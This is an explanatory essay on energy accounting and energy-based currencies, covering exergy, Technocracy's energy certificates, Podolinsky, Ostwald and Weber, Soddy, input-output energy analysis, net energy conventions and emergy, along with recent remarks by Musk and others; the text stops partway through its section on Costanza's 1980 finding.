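# Running an automated economy on one physical quantity, and what energy accounting got wrong

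## What would it mean to run an economy on one physical number?

Energy accounting means recording what an economy produces and distributes in units of energy, either alongside money or in place of it. Engineers and scientists have proposed versions of it for more than a century. The best known came from Technocracy, a North American movement of the 1930s whose members wanted to replace dollars with energy certificates. A related claim, the energy theory of value, holds that the energy used to make a good determines its price or its worth. Neither idea persuaded many economists, but the prospect of an economy run largely by AI systems and robots has revived both. The argument is that if machines do nearly all the work, wages disappear, money loses much of its purpose, and the things that remain scarce are those the machines need, chiefly electricity and raw material.

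### Energy, power and usable energy

Energy is the capacity to heat something, move it or otherwise change it. Physicists measure it in joules, and one joule is roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. Household bills use the kilowatt-hour, which equals 3.6 million joules and will bring about ten litres of cold water to the boil. Power is the rate at which energy flows. Its unit, the watt, is one joule per second, so a 1,000-watt heater uses a kilowatt-hour in an hour. The difference matters when designing a currency, because people owe each other amounts, such as kilowatt-hours, and a watt is a rate. A price of fifty watts is incomplete unless the seller adds how long the power must flow, just as a speed of fifty kilometres per hour doesn't give a distance without a travel time.

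The total amount of energy also never changes. An economy uses up energy's ability to do work, which engineers call exergy and define as the most work anyone could get out of a source as it comes into balance with its surroundings. People who speak of "consuming" energy nearly always mean exergy. Electricity is nearly all exergy. For heat at absolute temperature T in surroundings at T₀, the usable fraction is at most 1 − T₀/T. For heat at 40 °C (313 kelvin) in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin), that comes to about 6 percent. So a kilowatt-hour of this lukewarm heat contains as much energy as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but a factory could get far less work out of it.

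### Cost, price and worth

An umbrella might cost its maker four euros in materials, wages and machinery, and a shop might sell it for ten. It is worth perhaps thirty to a woman caught in a downpour on her way to a job interview, and nothing to a man with three umbrellas at home. Trade depends on these differences. The woman buys because the umbrella is worth more to her than ten euros, and the shop sells because it paid less than that. The energy used to make the umbrella is part of its cost and may or may not track its price, but it stays the same no matter who buys the umbrella or how much they need it.

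### Unit of account, predictor, objective

A proposal to measure an economy in energy could mean several things. The most modest is that energy should be the unit of account, the unit in which people record costs and debts. A baker could price a loaf at five kilowatt-hours instead of three euros, but changing the unit wouldn't determine whether five is the right price.

Or energy may be meant to predict prices. This is a factual claim that researchers can check against data. In its simplest form, the claim is p = k × e, where p is the price of a good, e is the energy that went into making it, and k is a constant for the whole economy. A good that took twice as much energy to make should then sell for twice as much. The claim could be false even in a country whose bookkeepers record everything in kilowatt-hours without difficulty.

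The most ambitious use makes energy the objective, the quantity that a planner, a company or an AI system tries to maximise or minimise. This is a choice of aim, so no price data could confirm or refute it. It is also incomplete until somebody specifies a direction. An engineer who cares about efficiency and an enthusiast for space settlement would both say they are optimising energy, though the engineer wants to use less of it per umbrella and the enthusiast wants total use to grow without limit.

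People once ran economies on gold. Under the gold standard a dollar was a fixed weight of gold, so gold anchored the unit of account. Hardly anyone concluded that the price of a loaf came from the gold in it, or that the American economy existed to dig up as much gold as possible. These mistakes are easier to make with energy, because everything needs it. But what a thing needs, what it is worth and what an economy should maximize are separate questions, so this universal need doesn't show that energy is what things are really worth or that more energy is better.

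A planner optimises an objective while staying within limits, called constraints. In "Grow as much food as possible on no more than 100 gigawatt-hours", food is the objective and energy is the constraint. Swapping the two would produce a very strange plan, in which the planner tries to use as much energy as possible while growing no more than a set amount of food.

A proxy, finally, is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. Electricity use is a fairly good proxy for economic activity. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending in his province because he did not trust the official output figures. Electricity use was a useful check because no official's promotion depended on it. If promotions had depended on it, the easiest way to report growth would have been to waste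 electricity, for example by leaving heaters on. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In its common form, the law is that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target.

### Musk's watts and tonnes

The most prominent person to talk this way today is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and nearly all of what he says about it is prediction. In November 2025, on a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, Musk brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people have whatever they want and no money, and added that some currencies rooted in physics would survive even there. The automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying "Energy is the true currency" and, shortly afterwards,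 giving the reason, "You can't legislate energy." Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, quotes him from the same conversation describing money as a "database for labor allocation". On this view, money steers people towards jobs and becomes pointless once robots do them. The monetary role that best fits energy here is unit of account, since energy is what would be left to count in.

Musk's example was Bitcoin, as Bitcoin Magazine's *Elon Musk Calls Bitcoin a ‘Fundamental’ And ‘Physics-Based Currency’* reported. It is an odd example because computers use electricity to compete for new bitcoins, but nobody can turn a bitcoin back into that electricity. Miners also use more electricity when the coin's price rises, which means much of the influence runs from price to energy use rather than the reverse.

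By March 2026 Musk was predicting what machines would want. According to the investment platform Longport, he said that future AIs will have no use for human currency and will care only about energy and mass, or wattage and tonnage. In June, a clip from his conversation with Peter Diamandis, the chairman of the XPrize Foundation, revived the wider argument that robots will produce so much that output outruns the supply of money and money stops being relevant (Fortune, 2026). The March remark is also a forecast, but "care about" sounds like an objective. It could equally describe a constraint, which would imply a very different machine. Such an AI would need energy the way a baker needs flour, as a means to something else, and the interesting question would be what its plans are for.

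The clearest statement came in Musk's interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in early August 2026 and released on 20 October, according to Коммерсантъ's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026). Musk said there will always be a currency, but it will be measured in fundamental physical quantities, such as power in watts and mass in tonnes. Linternaute's *Elon Musk prédit la fin du dollar et de l'euro* (2026) and an abridged Chinese transcript, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, agree on the substance. He was describing an economy up to a million times the size of today's, with robots on the ground and launchers on the Moon sending material into space. His statement is a forecast in which energy serves as a unit of account.

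Linternaute objects that watts and tonnes do not reflect usefulness, scarcity or demand. The objection fails if the physical quantity is only a unit of account, since a euro does not reflect them either; the prices that people write in euros do. It holds if the quantity is also meant to fix the prices. Naming two units at once creates a more awkward problem. A tonne of gravel is not equivalent to a tonne of copper, so somebody has to decide how many tonnes of each trade for a given supply of power. That exchange rate is a price that physics does not determine.

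Musk's critics have mostly responded to a separate claim of his, that abundance will make money irrelevant by 2036. He made it in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, which Lichtenberg's *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026) describes. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that when a reporter put the claim to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on Capitol Hill on 30 July, Altman was not persuaded and named the concentration of wealth and power as one of his greatest concerns. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think money will still matter in ten years." Altman was answering a question about the 2036 date, not judging energy as a currency, and the Isaacson interview was still almost three months from release.

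Others challenged the same point. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance", Lichtenberg reports. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked why Musk did not then pledge to give away his whole fortune by 2036. According to Kommersant, Musk answered that something of the kind was already in preparation. Royle asks who gets the larger home in the better location. Robots can build more houses, but the better location has limited room, and changing the unit does not decide who lives there.

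### Currencies backed by energy

Proposals to build such a currency on purpose are older than Musk's remarks. In 1921, Henry Ford suggested replacing gold with money backed by units of energy. The blogger andercot makes a more recent and fuller case in *Energy as a Currency* for backing money with kilowatt-hours, which means that whoever issues the money promises to exchange it for energy. Under this plan, a government would have to supply energy before it could spend, and the losses in storing and moving that energy would work as a natural tax on waste.

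This is a recommendation, and it uses energy in all three roles within a few pages. It makes the kilowatt-hour the unit of account, but its stated purpose is an objective, which is to make energy supply the thing that industry tries hardest to increase. It also makes a claim about prices, that because energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year for decades, an energy currency would hold both economic growth and inflation at 2 percent, and a unit of it would always buy the same amount. A currency with 2 percent inflation can't always buy the same amount, since it loses half its purchasing power in about 35 years. The backing doesn't fix what a kilowatt-hour buys either. It guarantees the holder a kilowatt-hour, but the price of a haircut in kilowatt-hours still depends on how many people want to be barbers.

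andercot is candid about the largest practical difficulty, which is saving. Batteries lose their charge. The best long-term store of large amounts of energy is hydrocarbon fuel buried underground, so a pension fund in this economy would look something like an oil reserve. A kilowatt-hour stored where nobody can reach it is no use as money either, as the essay acknowledges, and that means the unit is less uniform than it sounds: its worth depends on where and when the holder can have it.

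### Energy growth as a goal

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they use, as part of working out which of their radio signals astronomers might detect. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did then, Type II uses the full output of its star, and Type III uses that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous with the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power use in watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, which gives a K of about 0.73, and each increase of 0.1 requires ten times the power. Musk's million-fold economy would reach about 1.33 if its energy use grew in proportion.

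Kardashev used power consumption as a proxy for technical capability, and was neither forecasting nor recommending that it grow. The proxy was safe because no alien civilisation was trying to raise its score. The scale also doesn't measure what the power is used for, so a civilisation that runs hospitals gets the same K as one that heats empty rooms if both use the same amount of power.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, turned the ranking into a target. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the physicist Guillaume Verdon (writing as Beff Jezos) and a pseudonymous co-author describe life and civilisation as processes that get ever better at capturing free energy (roughly, exergy), and they urge readers to speed that process up. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) also makes growing energy use an objective. It proposes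 raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries, then multiplying that by a thousand.

Verdon's version starts from a supposed tendency of the universe, but the fact that something tends to happen, as rivers tend to flood, is no reason to help it along. Andreessen's argument that energy brings material abundance is better, but it makes energy a proxy for the abundance he wants. The thousandfold increase in energy is then worth having only as long as more energy keeps bringing more abundance.

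### What energy has going for it

The appeal of using energy is still understandable. Anyone with a meter can measure it, and a joule is the same in Lagos as in Oslo, whereas an inflation figure depends on whose shopping basket the statisticians choose. This applies only to energy that passes through a meter. The total energy used to make and deliver an umbrella, including at the steel mill and in the delivery van, is harder to measure. Every activity also needs energy. A factory can replace steel with plastic or a worker with a robot, but it cannot run without energy, so energy limits any plan, whether people or machines make it.

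Musk and andercot rely most on the argument that governments cannot create energy by decree, the way a central bank can create a trillion dollars by changing entries in a database. That is true, and it is a serious advantage for someone who fears that governments will create too much money. But governments strongly influence how much energy people get. andercot complains that nuclear fission is among the most heavily regulated forms of energy and that Germany deliberately ran down its own energy economy. A state that can do this can also change the value of a currency backed by kilowatt-hours. Abundant energy would threaten such a currency too. If energy supply grows nearly as fast as Musk expects the economy to grow, each kilowatt-hour will buy less and less of anything whose supply has not grown, such as a house in a better location.

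## How was energy accounting meant to replace prices?

The Technocrats wanted to end bargaining over prices by giving every good a fixed charge equal to the energy that went into making it. A currency backed by kilowatt-hours, of the kind andercot wants, would leave buyers and sellers to bargain as before. The Technocrats drew on fifty years of attempts to describe economic life in terms of energy, and several objections to those attempts also apply to their plan.

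### Podolinsky's farm accounts

Serhii Podolinsky, a Ukrainian doctor and socialist, published one of the earliest energy accounts of farming between 1880 and 1883. *Energy-related Issues in Early Economic Literature* (Martinez-Alier, 1986) sets out the calculation. Using French statistics from the 1870s, Podolinsky compared what a hectare yields under different uses. Natural pasture gave hay containing about 6.4 million kilocalories a year without any work from people or animals. Sown pasture gave about 7.9 million but took roughly 37,000 kilocalories of work by men and horses, so each kilocalorie of work added about 41 kilocalories of hay. The same comparison for wheat showed a gain of 22 kilocalories per kilocalorie of work. Podolinsky left out fertiliser and the coal that steam threshers burned, so his figures overstate the energy return of the more modern farms.

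Podolinsky then derived a condition for survival. The human body turns about a fifth of the energy in its food into muscular work. He lowered the figure to a tenth for society as a whole, because some people are too young, old or ill to work and everyone needs things besides food. Each unit of human work therefore has to bring in at least ten units of energy, or people go short. Podolinsky hoped to do more than set this rough but sensible physical limit. He sent his article to Karl Marx in 1880, explaining that he wanted to reconcile physics with the theory of surplus labour, Marx's idea that workers produce more than they receive in wages.

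In a December 1882 letter in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1882*, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels credited Podolinsky with the valuable discovery that labour can keep solar energy on the earth's surface for longer, but rejected every economic conclusion Podolinsky drew from it. Engels thought energy accounts were possible for hunting and fishing, but harder for farming, where they have to include manure and other supplies. He thought they were impossible for industry, because nobody could calculate the energy value of a hammer, a screw or a needle from what it took to produce it. Three days later, he added that one could translate into physics the old fact that industrial workers live off farm products, but would gain little by it.

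The first of these objections is weaker now, because economists can estimate the energy used to make a hammer by tracing what each industry buys from the others. The second holds up better, because even with an exact figure, Engels would have known only how much energy another hammer would take, not whether anyone needed one. Engels also unfairly accused Podolinsky of forgetting that people squander the solar heat stored in coal. Martinez-Alier shows that Podolinsky clearly distinguished between living on the yearly flow of sunlight and using up an old stock of it.

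### Ostwald's ratio and Weber's loom

Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, tried to explain all of human culture through energy. His central measure was an efficiency ratio, B/A, where A is the raw energy people put into a process and B is the part they get out in the form they wanted. A petroleum lamp turned about 2 percent of its fuel's energy into light, and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle about 10 percent. Ostwald held that culture advances as people gain more raw energy and improve this ratio. He judged nearly everything by this standard. He thought war was bad because it wastes energy, and he wanted a universal language partly to save the effort of translation.

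The sociologist Max Weber reviewed Ostwald's book in the year it came out. Weber (1909), in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*, considered how much energy it would take to weave a piece of cloth on a power loom and on a hand loom. The power loom's total would include its share of the coal, including the heat that escaped unused, and the energy of the people who tended it. If technical progress always meant greater energy efficiency, as Ostwald's account suggested, the power loom would have to use less energy than the hand weaver. Weber thought this was very wrong, because human muscle used its fuel more efficiently than the best generator could, yet had still lost the competition with machines. In Martinez-Alier's paraphrase, machine-woven cloth must take more energy than hand-woven cloth, yet nobody could doubt that the power loom was an advance.

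Weber offered this as a calculation somebody might attempt, and gave no measurements for either loom. Martinez-Alier supports him with rough efficiencies of as little as 5 percent for the steam engines of the time and about 20 percent for the human body. Mill owners cared about the cost of cloth, which depended heavily on how many hours of weaving they had to pay for, and a machine that wasted coal could still save many hours. Weber also argued that a device that turned sunlight into electricity might replace the steam engine even if it was far less efficient. Much of this has since happened with solar panels, most of which convert a smaller share of the energy that reaches them than a good coal plant does, but produce cheaper electricity in many places.

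Weber also complained that Ostwald had passed off his own values as physics. A beautifully made table contains no more usable energy than a lump of wood of the same size, so on Ostwald's ratio the cabinetmaker's skill is a pure loss. The ratio also favors hanging criminals, since that takes much less energy than building prisons and paying guards. If Ostwald rejected that conclusion, Weber wrote, he must be relying on something other than energy. Weber was even harsher about Ernest Solvay, the Belgian industrialist to whom Ostwald had dedicated the book. Solvay's formulas multiplied each person's useful energy by a coefficient for how useful it was to society. Weber replied that he and Solvay would choose completely different coefficients, and that physics could not settle who was right.

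Stewart, in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, holds this review mainly responsible for sociologists' long neglect of Ostwald. The neglect went further than Weber's argument justified, because he agreed that the physical and chemical balance sheets of economic development were worth drawing up. Martinez-Alier also criticizes Weber for explaining the victory of the power loom by costs without asking why coal was cheap. Its price reflected a belief that new discoveries or inventions would replace what people burned, and little concern for the needs of later generations. With more concern for them, coal would have cost more and the hand loom might have lasted longer. This is a good criticism of coal prices, but it does not justify Ostwald's ratio, because an efficiency figure does not show how much coal is left or what could replace it, which anyone worried about later generations needs to know.

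### Soddy's quarrel with debt

Frederick Soddy, an English chemist who won the 1921 Nobel Prize, is often counted among the founders of energy accounting, but he mainly attacked debt. He thought of real wealth as a flow that comes from sunlight and cannot be stored indefinitely. Grain rots and houses fall down, while debts grow by compound interest. A debt of £100 at 5 percent grows to about £13,000 in a century. Lenders can therefore collect what they are owed only if the economy keeps growing or the borrowers get poorer.

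Soddy blamed a banking system that let private banks create money by lending it. Soddy (1933), in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt*, wanted the state to issue all money, just fast enough to keep the general level of prices steady. Shops would go on setting prices as before. In the new preface, he wrote that his book was about a flaw in the monetary system, whereas Technocracy claimed to have found one in the price system. The Technocrats had made his book famous in America, and he thanked the American public for its interest in them. But according to Martinez-Alier, he also said that he did not understand their proposal to replace prices with energy certificates. Fezer (1938), in *The Energy Certificate*, a Technocracy pamphlet, complained that Soddy had come remarkably close to the right answer before remembering that he was an English gentleman.

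### The Technocrats' certificates

Howard Scott led Technocracy Inc., and its most capable theorist was M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist who later became famous for predicting that American oil production would peak around 1970. Hubbert shaped the movement's textbook, *Technocracy Study Course*, which first appeared in 1934. The Depression had left factories idle while people went without what those factories could make. The Technocrats concluded that North America had solved production but was failing at distribution. They argued that machines were replacing workers, so wages could no longer buy everything that industry could produce. Musk makes much the same argument about robots.

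The Technocrats thought money made the problem worse. Suppose, they wrote, that a government plans to produce 200 billion dollars' worth of goods in a year and hands out 200 billion dollars to buy them. Prices may change during the year, so the money may not buy the goods. Some people will save, which leaves goods unsold and causes factories to cut production. Others will get a larger share by trading, cheating or gambling, and may become rich enough to buy control of the system. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, wanted planners to compare plans in kind, without any common unit, whereas the Technocrats wanted to use energy as the common unit.

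Under the Technocrats' plan, a board of about a hundred directors, the Continental Control, would work out how much energy North America could use over the next two years. The Technocrats chose two years because a full cycle of production, including slow crops such as Cuban sugar cane, takes a little more than one. The board would then deduct the energy needed for new factories, roads, houses, hospitals and schools, for local transport and for the care of children, and divide the rest equally among all adults. The textbook gives 100,000 kilocalories per person per day, or about 116 kilowatt-hours, as an illustration. People would work from the age of 25 to 45 and keep the same income until they died. The stated reasons for equal incomes were that they would simplify the records and that the Technocrats saw no point in paying some people more when everyone would probably receive more than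 they could use.

Each adult receives this income as energy certificates, which work rather like personalised cheques. Only the named holder can use them. Nobody can sell them, lend them or give them away, and any left unspent after two years lapse. Without these rules, people could accumulate certificates and the old problems with money would return.

The energy cost of a product is the energy that a process uses in a given period divided by the number of items it makes. If making 1,000 pairs of shoes takes 23,000 units, each pair costs 23. Fezer's specimen certificate shows a blast-furnace worker with 13,090 units buying a pair of men's shoes for 23, which leaves 13,067. The full cost of the shoes would also have to include the energy used for the leather, the factory and the train that delivered them. The Technocrats believed that engineers could measure these costs with great precision.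 The unsigned *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010), by a later follower, more cautiously describes the charge as an approximation, averaged over a batch or a model.

The final step is to plan production from the purchase records. In the textbook's Lesson 21, which the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010) reproduces, clerks punch each used certificate with the item, the amount and the energy cost, and send it to a central office. Officials there can see what people buy, broken down by region, occupation, sex and age. The energy allotment is only an upper limit. If the board has budgeted for four billion tons of coal and people's purchases require only three, the remaining billion stays in the ground. Fezer mentioned, apparently as an advantage, that officials could also use the purchases to track a person's movements across the continent.

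In this plan, energy is the unit of account and a limit on total consumption. The Technocrats meant to abolish market prices, not predict that they follow energy costs, and they insisted that energy cost had nothing to do with value. Price data alone therefore can't refute them. The harder test is whether their fixed charges could do what prices do, such as determine who goes without when a good is scarce.

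### Eighty people and fifty seats

Suppose a society of 100 adults has 1,000 units of energy to use. The board deducts 400 for factories and public services, which leaves 600, or 6 units per adult. Making a coat takes 2 units, and so does providing a seat at a concert.

Suppose the factory has made 50 coats and 80 people want one. Thirty people go without, and each still has the 2 units they meant to spend. Those 60 units are exactly enough to make 30 more coats. Once the planners know about the shortage, they can order the coats, and the 30 people get theirs a few weeks late. The Technocrats had this sort of case in mind, and their method handles it well.

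A record of purchases shows that 50 people bought coats, but not whether 80 or 500 wanted them. The factory would also have to record the orders it could not fill, or at least how fast its shelves emptied. Either would be easy enough to add.

Suppose that 80 people want to hear a particular singer on Saturday, in a hall with 50 seats. The evening takes 100 units of energy, so each ticket costs 2 units, however many people want one. A ticket seller using money could raise the price until 30 people decided to do something else. Because everybody here has the same 6 units, selling to the highest bidder would avoid the usual objection that the rich outbid the poor, but the Technocrats' rules forbid it.

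The seats then have to be allocated some other way. A queue favours people with free time, and a lottery is as likely to give a seat to someone mildly curious as to a fan who has waited ten years to hear the singer. The winner can't sell the seat to the fan, because the fan's certificates are worthless to anyone else. An official could choose, but would have to judge who deserves a seat. Lesson 21 gives no rule for such cases.

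The fixed charge also causes trouble with an unpopular singer. If only 10 people come, the evening still takes about 100 units. Dividing by the audience gives a charge of 10 units each, which is more than anyone's entire income, when a sensible seller would cut the price. Dividing by the number of seats keeps the charge at 2 but leaves 80 of the 100 units uncharged.

The Technocrats' reply to all this was abundance. Fezer wrote that the certificate was "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions", and his example of a plentiful good was air, which nobody trades because there is enough for everyone. He thought industry could make any other necessary thing equally plentiful. That is a reasonable hope for coats, and partly for concerts, since a society can build larger halls, put on more performances and broadcast them. But industry can't fit 80 people into 50 seats on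 Saturday or give everyone the front row. Royle's larger home in the better location is scarce in the same way.

It was also doubtful that energy would be abundant. The Technocrats argued that consumption has a natural ceiling, because a person has only 24 hours in a day and sleeps for about eight of them. This limits how many hours people can spend consuming, but not how much energy they use in an hour. Flying a private plane for an afternoon takes far more energy than reading a novel. In the example, 6 units buy three things at 2 units each, so anyone who wants a fourth is short of energy, the one resource the Technocrats counted.

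The 2010 supplement tries to fill the gap with a "consumer profile", a file recording each person's job, qualifications and interests. A hunter's profile would give access to guns and ammunition, and an anthropologist's to sets of bones. For private pilots, the local flying club might become an agency that checks certificates and handles supplies. The supplement concedes that the market does most of this sorting now, mainly by income. Some clubs might do it well, but a pilot's chance of getting a plane would then depend on the people who run the club, and very little on the energy charge.

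### Why the movement faded

Technocracy grew quickly in the early 1930s and declined almost as fast. Its appeal rested on the claim that people were poor because they could not buy what industry could make, and Martinez-Alier argues that President Roosevelt's New Deal took this theme away from the movement. The Technocrats had also predicted that the price system would collapse, but it recovered. The Second World War then replaced the shortage of customers with a shortage of goods, and Fezer had said the certificates would not work when goods were scarce.

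The plan was also very hard to test. A town could not try it alone, because it required control of a whole continent's industry and, by Fezer's account, a region that did not depend heavily on others for energy and resources. Getting that control would have meant persuading voters to give up voting. Superiors would appoint people to nearly every post, and the hundred or so members of the Continental Control would choose the chief executive from among themselves. Fezer presented shopping as the replacement for elections, since the administration would learn from each purchase what people wanted. But planners can learn from a purchase of shoes only that someone wants shoes. Buyers could not use their purchases to object to how much energy the board had set aside for roads, or to remove the board.

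Scott's leadership did not help the movement. Martinez-Alier, who calls him a man of no intellectual distinction, describes a few thousand people who organised parades of grey cars, quarrelled among themselves and saw conspiracies among bankers and politicians. Humorists mocked the movement from the start, and a 1933 parody carried a foreword by "Horace Power Ergenjoule, Soddy Professor of Implied Science". By 1959 one of the movement's remaining periodicals was calling Fidel Castro a Vatican fascist.

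## Can the energy in a product be measured, and do prices follow it?

The Technocrats could charge 23 units for a pair of shoes only if somebody knew how much energy had gone into the leather, the sewing machine and the steel used to make the machine. By the 1970s researchers could do this calculation, which Engels had thought impossible, for whole economies. They used input-output analysis, the economist Wassily Leontief's method of tracing purchases between industries. The results also let them test whether prices follow energy.

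### Steel and machines

Steel mills use machines that are themselves made of steel, so the total energy in either product depends on the total in the other. Suppose a unit of steel takes 8.8 gigajoules (GJ, or billion joules) of fuel at the mill and wears out a fifth of a machine, while a machine takes 1 GJ at the machine works and half a unit of steel. If s is the total energy in a unit of steel and m the total in a machine, then s = 8.8 + 0.2m and m = 1 + 0.5s. Substituting the second equation into the first gives s = 9 + 0.1s, so a unit of steel takes 10 GJ in total and a machine takes 6 GJ.

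Adding up the stages gives the same answer. The mill's fuel and the fuel for building a fifth of a machine come to 9 GJ. That fifth of a machine contains a tenth of a unit of steel, which adds 0.9 GJ. The steel in the machinery used to make that tenth adds another 0.09 GJ, and with each further stage the total gets closer to 10 GJ. A meter at the machine works would record only 1 of the 6 GJ in a machine.

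Input-output analysis does this for every industry at once. The formula is ε = E(I − A)⁻¹, where ε lists the total energy used per unit of each product, E lists the direct energy use, A is a table of how much of every other product goes into a unit of each one, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up all the stages of production, just as 1/(1 − 0.1) adds up 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 and so on. In the example, E is (8.8, 1), the only nonzero entries in A are 0.2 and 0.5, and ε is (10, 6).

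Malcolm Slesser, who directed an energy research unit at the University of Strathclyde, was among the method's most careful defenders. Slesser (1978) warned in *Energy Analysis* that the tables give a historical average for a whole industry, whereas anyone planning to make more steel needs to know how much energy the next tonne will take. The tables also usually record purchases in dollars, so a firm that pays double for the same steel appears to have used twice the energy. Prices are therefore already part of the calculation before anyone compares its results with prices.

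### Choices that change the answer

Anyone measuring the energy in a product has to decide where to stop counting. Slesser's group calculated the energy needed to build a small council house in Scotland, using a survey that listed every nail and screw. They sorted the listed items into 247 classes of material and got a total of about 700 GJ. This was considerably more than the figures in common use, because earlier researchers had mostly counted the main materials and ignored many manufactured parts.

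The largest choice is whether to count the energy that workers use to eat, drive and heat their homes. Suppose the mill runs with almost no labour, and the households of the workers who build one machine use 4.5 GJ while they do it. Counting this as part of the machine gives m = 5.5 + 0.5s, and the totals for the steel and the machine both become 11 GJ. The machine's total was much lower than the steel's before this change in accounting, and now equals it, although the amount of fuel burned is the same.

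There are reasons both to count the energy workers use at home and to leave it out. A machine factory can't run without workers, and they can't live without energy. But they would heat their homes whether or not they built machines, and most people see warm homes as a purpose of the economy rather than an input to making machines. Energy analysts in the 1970s usually counted only the difference between a worker's household energy use and the national average, and then assumed that the difference was zero. Slesser knew of no detailed study of how large an error this caused.

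Many processes also make several products at once. Suppose a sheep farm uses 90 GJ a year and produces 800 kilograms of mutton and 100 kilograms of wool. Dividing the energy by weight gives the wool 10 GJ. If the mutton sells for €4,000 and the wool for €2,000, dividing by revenue gives the wool 30 GJ. If the price of wool then doubles, its share rises to 45 GJ, even though nothing on the farm has changed. Anyone who divides energy by revenue and then finds that energy follows price has partly assumed that result.

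Costanza and Neill (1984), in *Energy Intensities, Interdependence, and Value in Ecological Systems*, describe this problem and a second method that avoids prices but can give absurd results. The second method assumes that each product needs the same inputs as it would if it were made alone. If a farm that raised sheep only for meat would use 100 GJ to produce the same mutton, the wool's share is 90 minus 100, or −10 GJ. Costanza and Neill avoided both difficulties by assuming that the whole system uses as little primary energy as possible and calculating the energy figures on that basis. This works mathematically, but the figures describe a system that minimises energy use, and a real farm may have a different aim.

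Energy analysts also had to decide how to add coal to electricity. A kilowatt-hour of electricity contains 3.6 megajoules (MJ, or million joules), but a power station that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 10.8 MJ to make it. Counting the fuel is sensible for coal. For uranium, Slesser found three conventions in use, which gave different figures for the same reactor and output. Some analysts gave uranium no energy value, British and European statisticians counted the heat that the reactor captured, and others counted all the energy that splitting the atoms could release, which came to about 20 MJ per kilowatt-hour.

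### The conventions of 1974 and a law about net energy

By early 1974 the oil crisis had made energy figures popular, and analysts were using whatever rules they liked. Slesser recalls that opponents of nuclear power seized on any number that made it look bad, and that some faulty numbers stayed in circulation. The International Federation of Institutes for Advanced Study (IFIAS) therefore brought 24 people from nine countries to a remote country house in Sweden for a week to agree on rules.

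Their central measure was the gross energy requirement, the total energy resource that people must take from the ground to deliver a good or service. They preferred "requirement" to "cost", which they kept for money. When a process yields several fuels, they recommended dividing the energy among them in proportion to the heat each gives when burned. This suits a refinery but not a sheep farm, because meat and wool are not fuels. Four years later, Slesser still called how to divide energy among joint products the major unresolved question.

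Public Law 93-577, passed at the end of 1974, required federal officials to consider net energy when they evaluated research proposals for new energy technologies. Howard Odum, an American ecologist, had campaigned for the idea, which is appealing because a government would be foolish to pay for a fuel that takes more energy to produce than it delivers. People noticed only later that nobody had settled how to calculate net energy. The National Science Foundation paid for a workshop at Stanford in August 1975 to settle the method, but the participants declined to recommend a formula.

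King, Maxwell and Donovan (2015), in *Comparing World Economic and Net Energy Metrics, Part 1*, define net energy as the energy delivered minus the energy invested, and the energy return ratio as the energy delivered divided by the energy invested. A plant that extracts oil from tar sands might deliver 100 units of fuel, burn another 50 units of its own bitumen in the process, and buy steel and electricity that took 10 units to produce. If only the purchases count as investment, the plant's net energy is 90 and its ratio is 10. If the bitumen counts too, its net energy falls to 40 and its ratio to about 1.7.

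Slesser left the bitumen out because nobody else could have used it if the plant had not dug it up, whereas the steel and electricity came from the rest of the economy. His critic Gerald Leach was more worried about the stock in the ground. In one of Slesser's examples, a mine contains 56 units of coal, and extracting the 12 that are worth having makes the other 44 almost impossible to reach. Leach argued that the energy used at the surface hardly matters next to a loss of this size. His approach is right for working out how long the coal will last, while Slesser's is right for working out how much the mine takes from everyone else. If a law requires a figure for "net energy" without specifying which of these it means, applicants will report whichever suits them. King and colleagues complain that people still use the best-known term, energy return on investment (EROI), for several different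 formulas.

### Odum's emergy

Odum wanted to extend the accounting boundary back to the sun. His measure, emergy, converts every input into the solar energy needed to produce it, directly or indirectly. He put coal at roughly 40,000 joules of sunlight per joule, and electricity higher, because it takes several joules of coal to make one joule of electricity. This gives a common scale for coal, electricity, rain and human work. It also counts the contribution of soils and rivers, which conventional energy accounts leave at zero because nobody burned fuel to make them.

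Critics have objected most to the conversion factors. An analyst can check a mill's fuel use against its bills, but the conversion factor for coal depends on estimates of how much sunlight fell on ancient swamps and what share of it ended up in the seam. Odum's rule for joint products is also awkward because it assigns each product the full emergy of the process. Mutton and wool are each assigned all the emergy that went into the sheep, so analysts need further rules to avoid counting it twice when a household uses both.

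Emergy would be an odd measure of worth even if the figures were perfect. If two lumps of coal are chemically identical, but one comes from a swamp that used sunlight half as efficiently, that lump has twice the emergy but heats a room no better. Economists have made much the same complaint about every measure that values things by what went into them.

### Eighty-seven American industries

Robert Costanza, a former student of Odum's, reported in *Science* in 1980 that the dollar output of American industries was roughly proportional to the energy embodied in it, as long as he counted the energy required for labour and government. Robert Herendeen, who had helped to build the first energy tables of the American economy, replied that the method itself produced the result. The two then tested the question together.

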